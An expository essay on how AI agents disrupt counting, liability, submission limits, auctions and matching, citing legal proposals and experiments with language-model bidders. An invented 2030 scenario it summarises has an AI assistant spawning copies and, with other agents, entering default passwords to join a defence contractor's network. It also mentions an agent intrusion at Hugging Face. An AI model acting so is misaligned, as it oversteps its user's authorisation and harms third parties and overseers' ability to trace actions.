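| Licensed capacity | A temporary executor owes the work, and the original provider gets paid | 24 participants and 64 temporary executors |
| Successor | The original and its copy share the duty, and whichever does the work gets paid | 40 participants, 16 of them successors with shared duties |

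The routes, completion times and results of all 64 tasks were identical under the three rules. Someone watching only the computers could not have told which rule was in force or how many participants there were.

The choice would matter once another rule depended on the count. With a limit of two tasks per provider, the 32 suppliers under the new-supplier rule could do all 64 tasks, but the 16 providers under the licensing rule could do only 32. Under the successor rule, the organiser would also have to say whether the limit applied to each agent or to each family of copies.

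The licensing rule keeps the count low, but the executor that owes the work has no account and disappears afterwards. If a task failed, the customer would have a claim against an executor with no money, unless the rule also made the original provider responsible. The simulation never tested what happens when a duty is not met, because every task succeeded. Gurney and Morstatter say that their results have no bearing on incentives or efficiency.

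### Identifiers, credentials and companies run by AI

There are three main proposals for checking who is behind an agent or an account. They verify different things.

| Proposal | What it verifies | Who vouches for it | How it can fail | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and for whom | Usually whoever deployed the agent | Someone steals it, or the operator doesn't use one | Shops can track users, and attackers can target them |
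| Personhood credential | That a real person holds the account | An issuer that the site trusts | The holder lends or sells it | The issuer may learn who holds one |
| A-corp, a company run by AI | Which company authorised an action, and who owns it | A registry, plus the company's digital signature | The company has too little money, or one owner sets up many | Owners must disclose their identity, and each action leaves a record |

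The identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) could link an action to the agent's user, developers and operator. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a separate identifier for each running instance, such as a single chat session, much as each Boeing 747 is identified individually. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an identifier can also connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. This would help investigators when someone splits a harmful task into pieces that look harmless separately.

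Identifiers work well for tracing actions, but they are not enough to establish how many separate bidders there are. Bidder 2 could obtain a valid identifier for each of its accounts. To detect this, the auctioneer would have to check which party is behind each identifier and count all identifiers belonging to the same party as one bidder.

For a personal assistant, the right party to count is the principal. Meta operates Muse for millions of people, so a limit of two tickets per operator would leave all of them sharing two. A limit per principal avoids this, but it requires the shop to know something about who the principals are. Meta could protect their privacy by confirming that each agent acts for a different user without naming anyone. The shop would then have to trust Meta's count, and Meta would have some reason to overstate it.

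*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) presents such credentials as a way to distinguish who is real online while preserving privacy. To support a rule of one vote per person, an issuer has to check that each applicant is real and does not already hold a credential. A site that accepts several issuers also has to stop one person from using a credential from each. The system could show each site a different pseudonym, so that a site can recognise a returning visitor but different sites cannot match their records of that visitor.

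The credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that a person is now using it. Somebody could give it to a shopping agent, which is harmless if the rule is one account per person, or sell it to a ticket tout, which defeats the rule. The credential is attractive because it protects privacy, but this limits its use after an accident, because a victim cannot tell from a pseudonym whom to sue. In auctions of bundles, many of the bidders are companies, and a count of people is a poor guide to how many companies are bidding.

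Arbel and colleagues want one legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to handle both tracing and counting. An A-corp would own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Humans would own it and disclose their ownership, while AI systems would run it. An AI manager would hold a private cryptographic key and issue tokens that give other agents limited permissions. One token might allow an agent to inspect network settings, and another might allow purchases up to $100. A bank or shop would check the token before acting on a request. The law would treat everything signed this way as the A-corp's own act, so it could not blame a sub-agent.

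Outsiders would not have to count the AI processes inside an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to become a coherent unit, because a manager that shares its key with agents pursuing other goals will lose the company's money, and badly organised A-corps will go bankrupt. This prediction is based on an analogy with ordinary firms and depends on AI managers protecting resources as founders do. The simpler claim that a register of owners and a signed record would help investigators does not depend on this prediction.

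An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested. If an A-corp with $5,000 caused $1 million of damage, the victim might recover only $5,000. Courts can hold a company's owners liable in some cases, such as fraud or inadequate funding, and Arbel and colleagues want them to do so readily. One person could also register several A-corps and bid under all their names. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding costs to discourage this. Such costs would probably stop someone from creating a million companies, but not a bidder who needs only two and stands to gain more than a second registration costs, so the auctioneer would still have to compare owners.

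CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) reports that Argentina's government sent a bill to its Congress on 29 May 2026 that would create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the law has given personality to nonhuman things such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers for two thousand years, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. That is a reason for caution about an A-corp, which would keep a human owner but might have no human who knew why it did something.

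### Who is bound by an agent's purchase

When an agent makes a mistake, the user and the shop are often known, and the question is who has to pay. In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, for example by accepting a platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action counts as that of the person who used the system for that purpose. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

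The user cannot escape this rule merely because the outcome was a surprise. Under an optional article, however, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If a shopper asks an agent for one keyboard at $15 and the agent orders 12 at the normal price, the shop may have no reason to suspect an error, and the shopper is probably bound. If the agent instead offers $1,500 for one keyboard, the shop should realise that something is wrong.

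The keyboard pickup that Muse arranged for Matt Robb would be a harder case. If the arrangement counted as a contract, the Model Law would probably attribute it to him, because the law does not require the user to know about each step the system takes. The optional article would not help him much, since the buyer had little reason to think that Robb was unaware of the visit.

It is also unclear how the optional article applies when both sides use agents, because it may be that nobody at the shop saw the strange offer. The drafters considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party deployed it, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

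American law starts from a similar position. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

The 1999 act also lets an individual undo some mistakes. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website can cancel if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must notify the shop promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. But this protection covers errors an individual makes when dealing with another party's system. It does not clearly help a shopper whose own agent types 11, so she may have to rely on the general law of mistake or the shop's returns policy.

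A legislature could extend the same right to errors by a shopper's agent. Some shoppers would blame their agents for purchases they merely regretted, although the duty to return the goods would limit the damage. Shops could mostly avoid the problem by asking for confirmation of unusual orders, since the right applies only when the buyer had no chance to correct the error.

These rules determine whose act it was, but someone else may ultimately bear the loss. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the Model Law leaves users free to bring claims against the company that supplied the system. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses that prefer to settle such questions in advance. Their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, developed in collaboration with UNCITRAL, was still a working draft in May 2026.

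### A breach that crosses several operators

Contract rules do little for a victim who never dealt with the agent's user. Arbel and colleagues open their article with an invented case of this kind, set in 2030. A man lets his Claude assistant speed up his home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and works with cheap Qwen agents that examine nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa and an outside service called MeshBoost also take part. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his home has been using a defence contractor's network.

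One or more of the agents had entered default passwords. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and MeshBoost claims that its AIs only relayed data. The records show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

A personhood credential would not help here, because nobody doubts that the man is real. An agent identifier could show who ran the mysterious Claude, but only if another system had required one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that services which also deal with ordinary software would find it harder to require identifiers. The contractor's router, for example, accepted a default password from anyone.

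With an A-corp, the man's assistant could have given the Qwen agents tokens that allowed them only to look at nearby routers. The signed record would then show what he had authorised. But a token restrains an agent only where something checks it, and the router would not have checked. The signed record might also end where MeshBoost's began, so investigators would need both companies' records and a way to match them.

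The number of agents matters less here than the number of operators. The Hugging Face intrusion involved hundreds of agents, but Pearson points out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that OpenAI was both the maker and the user of the model. With OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own machines with any model, the maker and the user may be strangers. Someone else may also have retrained the model or merged it with another.

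When investigators cannot separate the operators' contributions, a court could hold them jointly liable. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. Suppose the contractor's repairs cost $90,000 and one of the three operators at fault has vanished. If each operator owes only an equal share, the contractor recovers $60,000. If each is liable for the whole amount, the contractor can collect all $90,000 from either remaining operator, which can then seek a contribution from the other.

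Joint liability would give operators a strong reason to keep records and find out whom their agents work with. But it would make careful operators pay for harm caused by careless ones, and large companies might respond by refusing to deal with small or unfamiliar operators.

A narrower rule would make an operator responsible for any unidentified agent it brought into a task, unless it could produce a record showing who ran that agent. In the invented case, the loss from the unidentified Claude would fall on whoever let it in, perhaps MeshBoost. If neither side had a reliable record, they would share the loss. Making the operators pay for missing records seems fairer than leaving the loss with the contractor, although the contractor could also have changed its default password.

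## Limits that relied on human time and effort

An institution that can count its participants can limit how much each one uses. But journals, employers and grant programmes have often relied on people's limited time instead, as The RealReal did with its cart.

Suppose that applying for a $1,000 grant takes two hours, and the applicant values her time at $30 an hour. Applying costs her $60, so it is worthwhile only if her chance of success, *p*, satisfies

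*p* × $1,000 ≥ $60.

The applicant needs at least a 6% chance of success for applying to be worthwhile. If an agent can prepare the application for $0.10, she needs only a 0.01% chance.

Now suppose that 100 people have serious proposals, each with a 20% chance of deserving a grant, and 10,000 other people have proposals with a 1% chance. If applying costs $60, only the 100 people with serious proposals apply. If each application takes an hour to read, the reviewers spend 100 hours and find about 20 proposals to fund. If applying costs $0.10, everyone applies. The extra 10,000 applications contain about 100 good ones, but the reviewers would need about 100 hours to find each one, compared with five hours before.

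If the reviewers have only 500 hours and review 500 applications chosen at random, they will find about six to fund. They do five times as much work as before and fund less than a third as many proposals. A serious applicant's chance drops from 20% to about 1%, which makes her application worth about $10, less than the $60 of time it takes to write. She either gives up or starts using an agent too. The other applicants still expect about $0.50 from an application that costs them $0.10, so they have no reason to stop.

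Real reviewers would look for signs of quality instead of choosing at random, but some of those signs used to come from effort. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes the polished manuscript as a "proof of work" that generative AI has made worthless. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports a similar problem with tailored cover letters on an online labour platform that introduced an AI tool for writing them. Afterwards, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the applicant got a callback fell by about half. Employers relied more on work histories, which do little to help people looking for a first job.

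### Floods of papers and bug reports

Monthly submissions to arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Moderators used to restrict the few people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write, but Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI tools have put this "practical limit" in doubt. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to The Insider (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a relatively small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

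Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to look at them too. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. Five co-authors could upload ten papers a month this way. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv also threatens authors with a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist.

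The Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory (JPART) received 45 to 50 submissions a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026, an increase its editors largely blame on generative AI. In July, JPART (2026) introduced a cap on submissions per author, with slightly looser limits for the first year. From 2027, an author may submit three papers a year, but must stop after two if the editors reject both without sending them to reviewers. Each paper counts against every listed author, so the five co-authors who could upload ten papers a month to arXiv could submit only three joint papers a year to JPART.

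Other journals have made similar changes. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, reports that *The Accounting Review* now limits each author to eight first-round submissions in any 24 months. *California Management Review* introduced a submission fee in September 2026 because its existing caps had not been enough. Lawford also cites research on *Organization Science*, where submissions rose 42% after the launch of ChatGPT. Most of the increase came from papers with substantial AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without review.

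Even respectable papers can overwhelm reviewers. At ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which organises peer review for computational linguistics conferences, submissions rose by 62% between the January and May 2026 cycles, from 10,518 to 17,087, while the number of reviewers rose by 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ARR, 2026) attributes the strain to too many "good-faith, properly formatted research papers" and does not mention AI, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI tools.

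Software projects have had the same problem with security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its payments for reported vulnerabilities in January 2026. He said that fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports had described a real vulnerability. Without a payment, even a report that costs $0.10 to produce may not be worth sending, but the people who found real vulnerabilities also lost theirs.

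Another crude response was to refuse all papers on a topic. The social science repository SocArXiv rejected papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

### Replacing the lost effort

A fee is the simplest substitute for effort. In the grant example, charging $59.90 would restore the 6% threshold exactly. A fee also works when the institution cannot tell who is behind each application, because a party that applies under a hundred names pays a hundred times.

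Economics journals have long charged submission fees. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) examined 500 journals and found that 113 charge authors to submit, with a median fee of $143. Fees are most common among the highest-ranked journals, with 34 of the top 50 charging one. Long waits for a decision also discourage submissions, so a slow journal can limit its queue with a smaller fee.

A fee favors authors who value publication highly, and their papers may not be the best ones. An author deterred by one journal's fee may also send the same paper to another journal. Fourie cites evidence that fees limit the choices of accounting and finance authors with fewer resources, although 88 of the journals in his census offer waivers to authors in low-income countries. *Position* (2026), a paper on conferences and automated research agents, suggests spending fee revenue on reviewing. Journals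 could do this, but only ten in Fourie's census report paying referees in any form.

Websites can charge agents in a similar way. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point to "pay-per-crawl", a feature from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare that lets site owners charge agents for visits. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (2025) presents a model in which a publisher does better by charging agents a toll than by blocking them or doing nothing.

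A refundable deposit costs authors money mainly when they submit bad papers. If a journal takes $100 and returns it when the paper passes the editor's first screening, an author with a 95% chance of passing pays $5 on average, and one with a 10% chance pays $90. The journal should probably give forfeited deposits to someone else, or it would earn money by rejecting papers. JPART's limit on early rejections is similar to a deposit, except that authors lose the right to submit again instead of money.

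Lawford models an author who may submit only a fixed number of papers and so picks the best ones. If each author has eight drafts, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the journal can review an average of two per author, a quota of two gives the submitted papers an average quality of 0.83. If authors had more drafts to choose from, this average would rise without adding to the reviewers' work.

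If the journal used a fee instead, and everyone found it equally burdensome, average quality would be slightly higher, at about 0.88. This is because authors could submit every excellent draft they had, even if they had five, and submit nothing if they had none. But suppose half the authors find the fee twice as burdensome, perhaps because no employer pays it for them. To keep the same total number of submissions, the journal has to set the fee so high that these authors submit nothing. The others submit about four papers each, with an average quality of 0.75. Average quality would be higher if the authors deterred by the fee tended to have weaker papers.

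The argument for quotas depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference that accepted about 25% of papers, where authors' median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70%. But at the machine learning conference ICML, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Under a quota, authors only have to rank their papers, so overestimating all of them does little harm.

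Unlike fees, quotas depend on identity checks. At journals, quotas would usually apply to the human authors responsible for each paper.

A lottery saves reviewers from comparing every submission, but each extra entry gives the sender another chance, so a lottery also needs an entry limit. The machine learning conference ICLR uses both. For its 2027 meeting, no author may appear on more than 20 papers, and the organisers will reject excess papers at random if the authors do not withdraw them first. An author with 25 papers therefore has a good reason to withdraw the weakest five before the draw. Co-authors may lose their only paper because someone else on it submitted too many.

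Some conferences require authors to review other papers in return for submitting their own. If each paper needs three reviews and its authors must supply three, reviewing capacity grows with submissions. ICML requires most authors with four or more submissions to review, and warns that it may reject all of a reviewer's own papers if they neglect this duty. It also gives the best quarter of reviewers free registration.

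Compulsory reviewing burdens people who have little time or are not yet qualified to review. ICLR allows an author to submit only one paper that has no eligible reviewer among its authors. Its organisers defend the limit by saying that much of the recent growth across machine learning conferences comes from such papers. When ACL Rolling Review increased its authors' compulsory reviewing after the May deadline, many complained. It replied that it had no volunteers to do the reviewing instead.

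Agents can also do the work that an institution asks for in return. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a *Nature* report that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at one major AI conference. Törnberg proposes giving credits for reviews, but expects superficial reviews and collusion unless someone checks the reviews.

| Replacement | What it needs | Who bears most of the burden |
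|---|---|---|
| Fee | A way to collect payment | People without funding, unless they get a waiver |
| Refundable deposit | A reliable first screening | People short of cash and newcomers who misjudge the standard |
| Quota | A way to link submissions to a responsible party | Productive authors, and large teams if a paper counts against everyone |
| Lottery | A limit on entries, and candidates of similar quality | Strong applicants, who lose part of their advantage |
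| Work in return | A way to check the quality of the work | Newcomers and people with little time |

A quota seems the best default for journals, which already know their authors' names. A fee or deposit is more useful where anyone can open another account. Institutions can also reduce how much people have to read. Kostakos suggests a 1,500-word brief for human reviewers, with an appendix of any length for AI models to check. At ten minutes per brief, the grant reviewers could read 3,000 briefs in their 500 hours, but more than 7,000 would still be unread.

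### Races to be first

Other rules relied on limited human speed. Most stock exchanges trade continuously, which means a computer handles orders one at a time as they arrive. The first order to accept an offer gets it. An advantage of a thousandth of a second was worthless when people placed orders by telephone, but it is valuable now that trading firms use software.

Suppose a dealer offers to sell 100 shares at $10.01, and then public news raises their value to $10.05. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer, while nine other firms send orders to buy. If all ten are equally fast, one of the buy orders will arrive before the cancellation nine times out of ten, and the dealer will lose $4. Dealers charge ordinary investors more to cover such losses, and every firm has a reason to become slightly faster than the others.

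*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies the race for speed between Chicago and New York, where traders buy and sell two products that track the same share index. When the price moved in one city, a fast firm could profit by trading on the old price in the other. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity stayed roughly the same. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for a message between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

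They proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which work as follows:

1. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, for example a tenth of a second each.
2. During an interval, traders can submit, change or cancel orders without seeing each other's new orders.
3. At the end, the exchange combines these with the unfilled orders from earlier intervals. It works out how many shares traders want to buy and sell at each price.
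4. If some buyers are willing to pay what some sellers ask, all trades take place at a single price at which supply meets demand. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, those from earlier intervals go first, and the exchange divides the remainder without regard to arrival time within the interval.
5. The exchange publishes the result, and unfilled orders carry over unless traders cancel them.

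In the earlier example, the dealer would now usually have time to cancel. Even if the dealer didn't, the nine firms would bid against each other for the same 100 shares. Each would pay up to $10.05, so the price would rise to about that level and the dealer would lose almost nothing. Being a tenth of a millisecond faster would matter only if the news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which would happen 0.1% of the time.

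Ordinary market data show the order that won each of these races but not the orders that arrived too late. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) obtained the London Stock Exchange's record of all messages, including the failed ones, for 43 trading days in 2015. They found about one race per minute for each of the largest companies' shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

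The average race was worth only half the smallest possible price change. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill still estimate that eliminating these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is less certain because they extrapolated it mostly from London. Exchanges that earn money by selling speed had little reason to adopt the new design.

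An agent built on a language model is far too slow for these races, but it can easily beat a person to a concert ticket or a restocked pair of shoes. A seller could use the same remedy by collecting requests for an hour and then drawing names, with one entry per customer.

### Deadlines and last-second bids

Online auctions that close at a fixed time also depend on how quickly people can react. On eBay, a bidder enters a maximum, and the site bids just enough to keep them ahead, up to that amount. Bidders could enter their true maximum on the first day and leave, but many enter a low figure and raise it when someone outbids them. A rival can therefore gain by bidding too late for them to respond.

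*Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared eBay with the auctions that Amazon then ran. Amazon's auctions stayed open until ten minutes had passed without a bid. On eBay, the last bid came in the final five minutes in about 40% of computer auctions and 59% of antiques auctions. On Amazon, the last bid came that late, or after the scheduled close, in only about 3% of auctions in each category. The two sites differed in other ways, but later laboratory experiments found the same effect of the closing rule.

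Suppose Ana would pay $100 for a camera in an auction with a fixed deadline but has so far bid only $60. Ben, who would pay $80, bids that amount with five seconds left. Ana cannot react in time, so Ben gets the camera for about $61. If Ana had an agent that could respond within a second, she would win for about $81. Agents could therefore make a fixed deadline work better at first, because the camera would go to the person who values it more. But Ben could also use an agent to bid in the last tenth of a second, and the two would again be competing to react fastest, now over fractions of a second.

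Amazon's ten-minute extension removes the advantage of bidding late, however fast the bidder is. But agents don't get bored, so they can prolong an auction for hours. If two agents raise the price from $60 to $100 in steps of $1, and each waits almost ten minutes before responding, the auction lasts more than six hours longer. A ten-second extension would be enough for agents but would exclude most people. When both take part, the extension has to be long enough for people, and a larger minimum step can shorten the auction.

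### Whether the old friction was fair

Rationing by effort was often unfair. Suppose applying for a $1,000 grant takes two hours, and applicants value that time at $60. Someone with a free evening needs a 6% chance of success to make applying worthwhile, but a parent who must also pay $90 for childcare needs a 15% chance. People who write slowly in English or struggle with forms face a similar disadvantage. Agents can help them, and Shahidi and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic help with application essays significantly increased job seekers' chances of being hired. Banning agents to restore these limits would take this help away from the people who need it most.

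However, much of this benefit could disappear once everyone has an agent. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether congestion would cancel the gains from easier searching. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers' agents contact service providers. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and total welfare fell by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the grant example leads to a similar result, because an application that took little effort helps the parent very little if the reviewers never read it.

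A limit of one application per person would let her use an agent and still have a reasonable chance of having her application read. It would also treat her the same as the applicant with the free evening, who had an advantage when applying took time. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites earlier research on matching platforms, which found that limiting or redirecting applications can restore the welfare lost to congestion.

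Explicit limits can also be unfair, as ICLR's rule for newcomers and a fee without waivers show. But the people affected can see such a limit and argue for an exemption, and the institution can change it. arXiv calls its limit a stopgap, and JPART will review its cap in June 2027. Grant applicants used to need two free hours, but nobody reviewed that requirement because it was never written down.

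## Auctions, matching and bargaining when agents decide

An institution that has limited the number of bids or applications still needs a mechanism to choose among them. Economists have designed several mechanisms in which participants do best by being honest, but people often don't realize this and try to game the rules. AI agents also make mistakes in these mechanisms, but often different ones.

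### When the honest bid is the best bid

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The VCG auction described earlier works this way when there is a single item. Suppose the item is worth $30 to a bidder, and her two rivals bid $25 and $20. If she bids $30, she wins, pays $25 and gains $5. If she bids $24, she loses and gains nothing. If she bids $40, she still wins and pays $25, but had a rival bid $35, she would have paid $35 and lost $5. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she can never do better than bid her true value, which makes the auction strategy-proof.

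Many people don't see this. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites laboratory experiments in which people mostly bid more than the item was worth to them. It also cites evidence that some American doctors misreport their preferences when they apply for hospital training posts, even though the matching scheme rewards honesty and their careers depend on the result.

Part of the difficulty is that a dishonest bid can look attractive. A bidder who values the item at $30 could bid $24, win at a price of $1 and gain $29, or bid honestly, lose and gain nothing. To see that honesty is still better, the bidder has to compare how both bids do against each possible set of rival bids.

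In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard that removes the need for this comparison. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a participant might first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

An ascending clock auction meets this standard. The price rises in small steps, and at each step every bidder decides whether to stay or leave for good. The last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which the final rival left. If the item is worth $30 to a bidder and the price has reached $20, she gains nothing by leaving. If she stays and plans to leave at $30, at worst she also gains nothing, so staying is safe. Against the same two rivals, she again wins at about $25.

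People bid more accurately in clock auctions, but obviousness may not be the whole reason. According to a study by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that Zhu and colleagues cite, people did better when they could see the rising price and learn when rivals dropped out. Deciding step by step added no significant benefit.

### How language models bid

Zhu and colleagues ran both kinds of auction with AI models as bidders. Each auction had three bidders, whose values the researchers drew at random between $0 and $49. In the clock version, the price rose 50 cents at a time, and bidders did not learn when others left. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

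| Model | Sealed second-price bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too low on average, whereas people usually bid too high. The averages understate some large errors because high and low bids partly cancel out. Claude's sealed bids were about $2 above or below its value.

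The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and their most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit. This makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o planned to do this in 66% of its first-price auctions and 68% of its second-price auctions, so the payment rule had almost no effect on how often it chose this plan. In the clock auction, a model only had to compare the current price with its value, and no model stayed in much beyond that value.

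These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Zhu and colleagues chose them because they still made enough mistakes to study. An appendix covers GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose sealed bids differed from their values by only about three cents on average. A clock auction would help bidders this accurate very little, but it would still help people bidding against them.

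### Matching without prices

Schools and hospitals usually allocate places without charging whoever values them most. Many use deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. For school places, it works as follows:

1. Each student ranks the schools, and each school has a priority order over the students.
2. Each student applies to her first choice.
3. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
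4. Each rejected student applies to the next school on her list. That school compares her with the students it is holding, and may drop one of them to make room.
5. When nobody is left to apply, the provisional places become final.

A computer carries out all the applications and rejections after the students have submitted their rankings.

Suppose three schools have one place each. Dana and Eli both rank North first, South second and West third. Fay ranks South first, then North, then West. North's priority order is Fay, Dana, Eli, while South's is Eli, Fay, Dana. West takes anyone. Each student starts by applying to their first choice. North keeps Dana and rejects Eli. Eli then applies to South, which drops Fay for him. Fay applies to North, which drops Dana for her. Dana applies to South, is rejected, and ends up at West. Fay gets North and Eli gets South.

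This outcome is stable, which means no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have. Dana would rather be at North, for example, but Fay has higher priority there. Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof for the students. Eli lost nothing by applying to North first, because South considered him on the same terms when he applied there later.

But the outcome is not efficient for the students, because Eli and Fay would both be happier if they swapped places, and Dana would still be at West. The swap would break stability because Eli would then hold a place at North that Dana wants and has a stronger claim to. No mechanism can always be both stable and efficient for the students, so designers have to choose which property matters more.

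### Agents in five matching schemes

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared free negotiation with deferred acceptance and four alternatives to it. In each trial, five agents on one side of the market, such as job seekers, sought partners among five on the other, such as companies. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and knew everyone's preferences. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of three settings and five sets of preferences.

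The agents negotiated by exchanging messages for up to 30 rounds. In one version, the researchers paired them at random each round, and in the other, the job seekers chose whom to contact.

Deferred acceptance gave a stable result in at least 86% of trials under every condition, while negotiation between random pairs never did so in more than 60%. Agents that chose their own contacts did better than random pairs. They reached stable results in less than 70% of trials in most conditions, but in 99% or 100% of trials in three conditions, all of which had preferences that allowed an outcome to be both stable and efficient.

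The results for efficiency were similar. A scheme in which job seekers choose in a random order was efficient for them in at least 99% of trials, compared with 46% at best for random pairs. Under one set of preferences, GPT-5.2 agents that chose their own contacts averaged 88% and beat some of the formal mechanisms. So agents can sometimes negotiate a good result, but a market organiser would have to know in advance that the preferences were suitable.

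A truthful report in these experiments means that an agent submitted exactly the ranking it had received.

| Mechanism | How it works | Truthful agents | Truthful people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Schools hold places provisionally | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Also sets aside claims that block others without helping the claimant | 87% | About 70% |
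| Random serial dictatorship | Students choose in a random order | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Students trade their priorities | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% in two studies |
| Boston mechanism | Each acceptance is final at once | Low | Many people misreport |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison of agents with people, because the researchers reused the instructions and preferences from a human experiment. The agents were more truthful than people in both. As theory predicts, they were more truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance than under the efficiency-adjusted version, which is not strategy-proof, whereas people had done the opposite.

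This was an easy test of honesty in one respect, since the agents only had to copy a list of five names. Some also mentioned a mechanism's name or its best strategy without being told, so they had probably learned about it from their training data. They might do worse with a mechanism that no textbook covers. Agents also misreported more often when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules were identical.

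### Explaining the rules to an agent

Changing a mechanism's instructions can be easier than changing the mechanism itself. Zhu and colleagues also tested deferred acceptance, with four students and four schools. The models ranked an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. When the researchers added a short explanation of why honesty is safe, which began "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate", the average fell to 0.2%.

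A similar explanation helped in the second-price auction. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Spelling out what happens when a bid wins or loses cut it to $1.29. The auction results are less certain because they narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for all twenty prompts the researchers tried.

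Prompting the models to think harder about strategy mostly increased their errors. Telling them to plan for rejection by their first choice raised ranking errors from 4.2% to 7.8%, and asking what other students might expect them to do raised them to 9.1%. In the auction, asking them to predict their rivals' behaviour added $0.76 to the average error. Zhu and colleagues suspect that when a model has not identified honesty as the best strategy, the extra reasoning produces arguments for departing from it. A shopper who tells an agent to "be strategic" could therefore get a worse result, at least in a strategy-proof mechanism.

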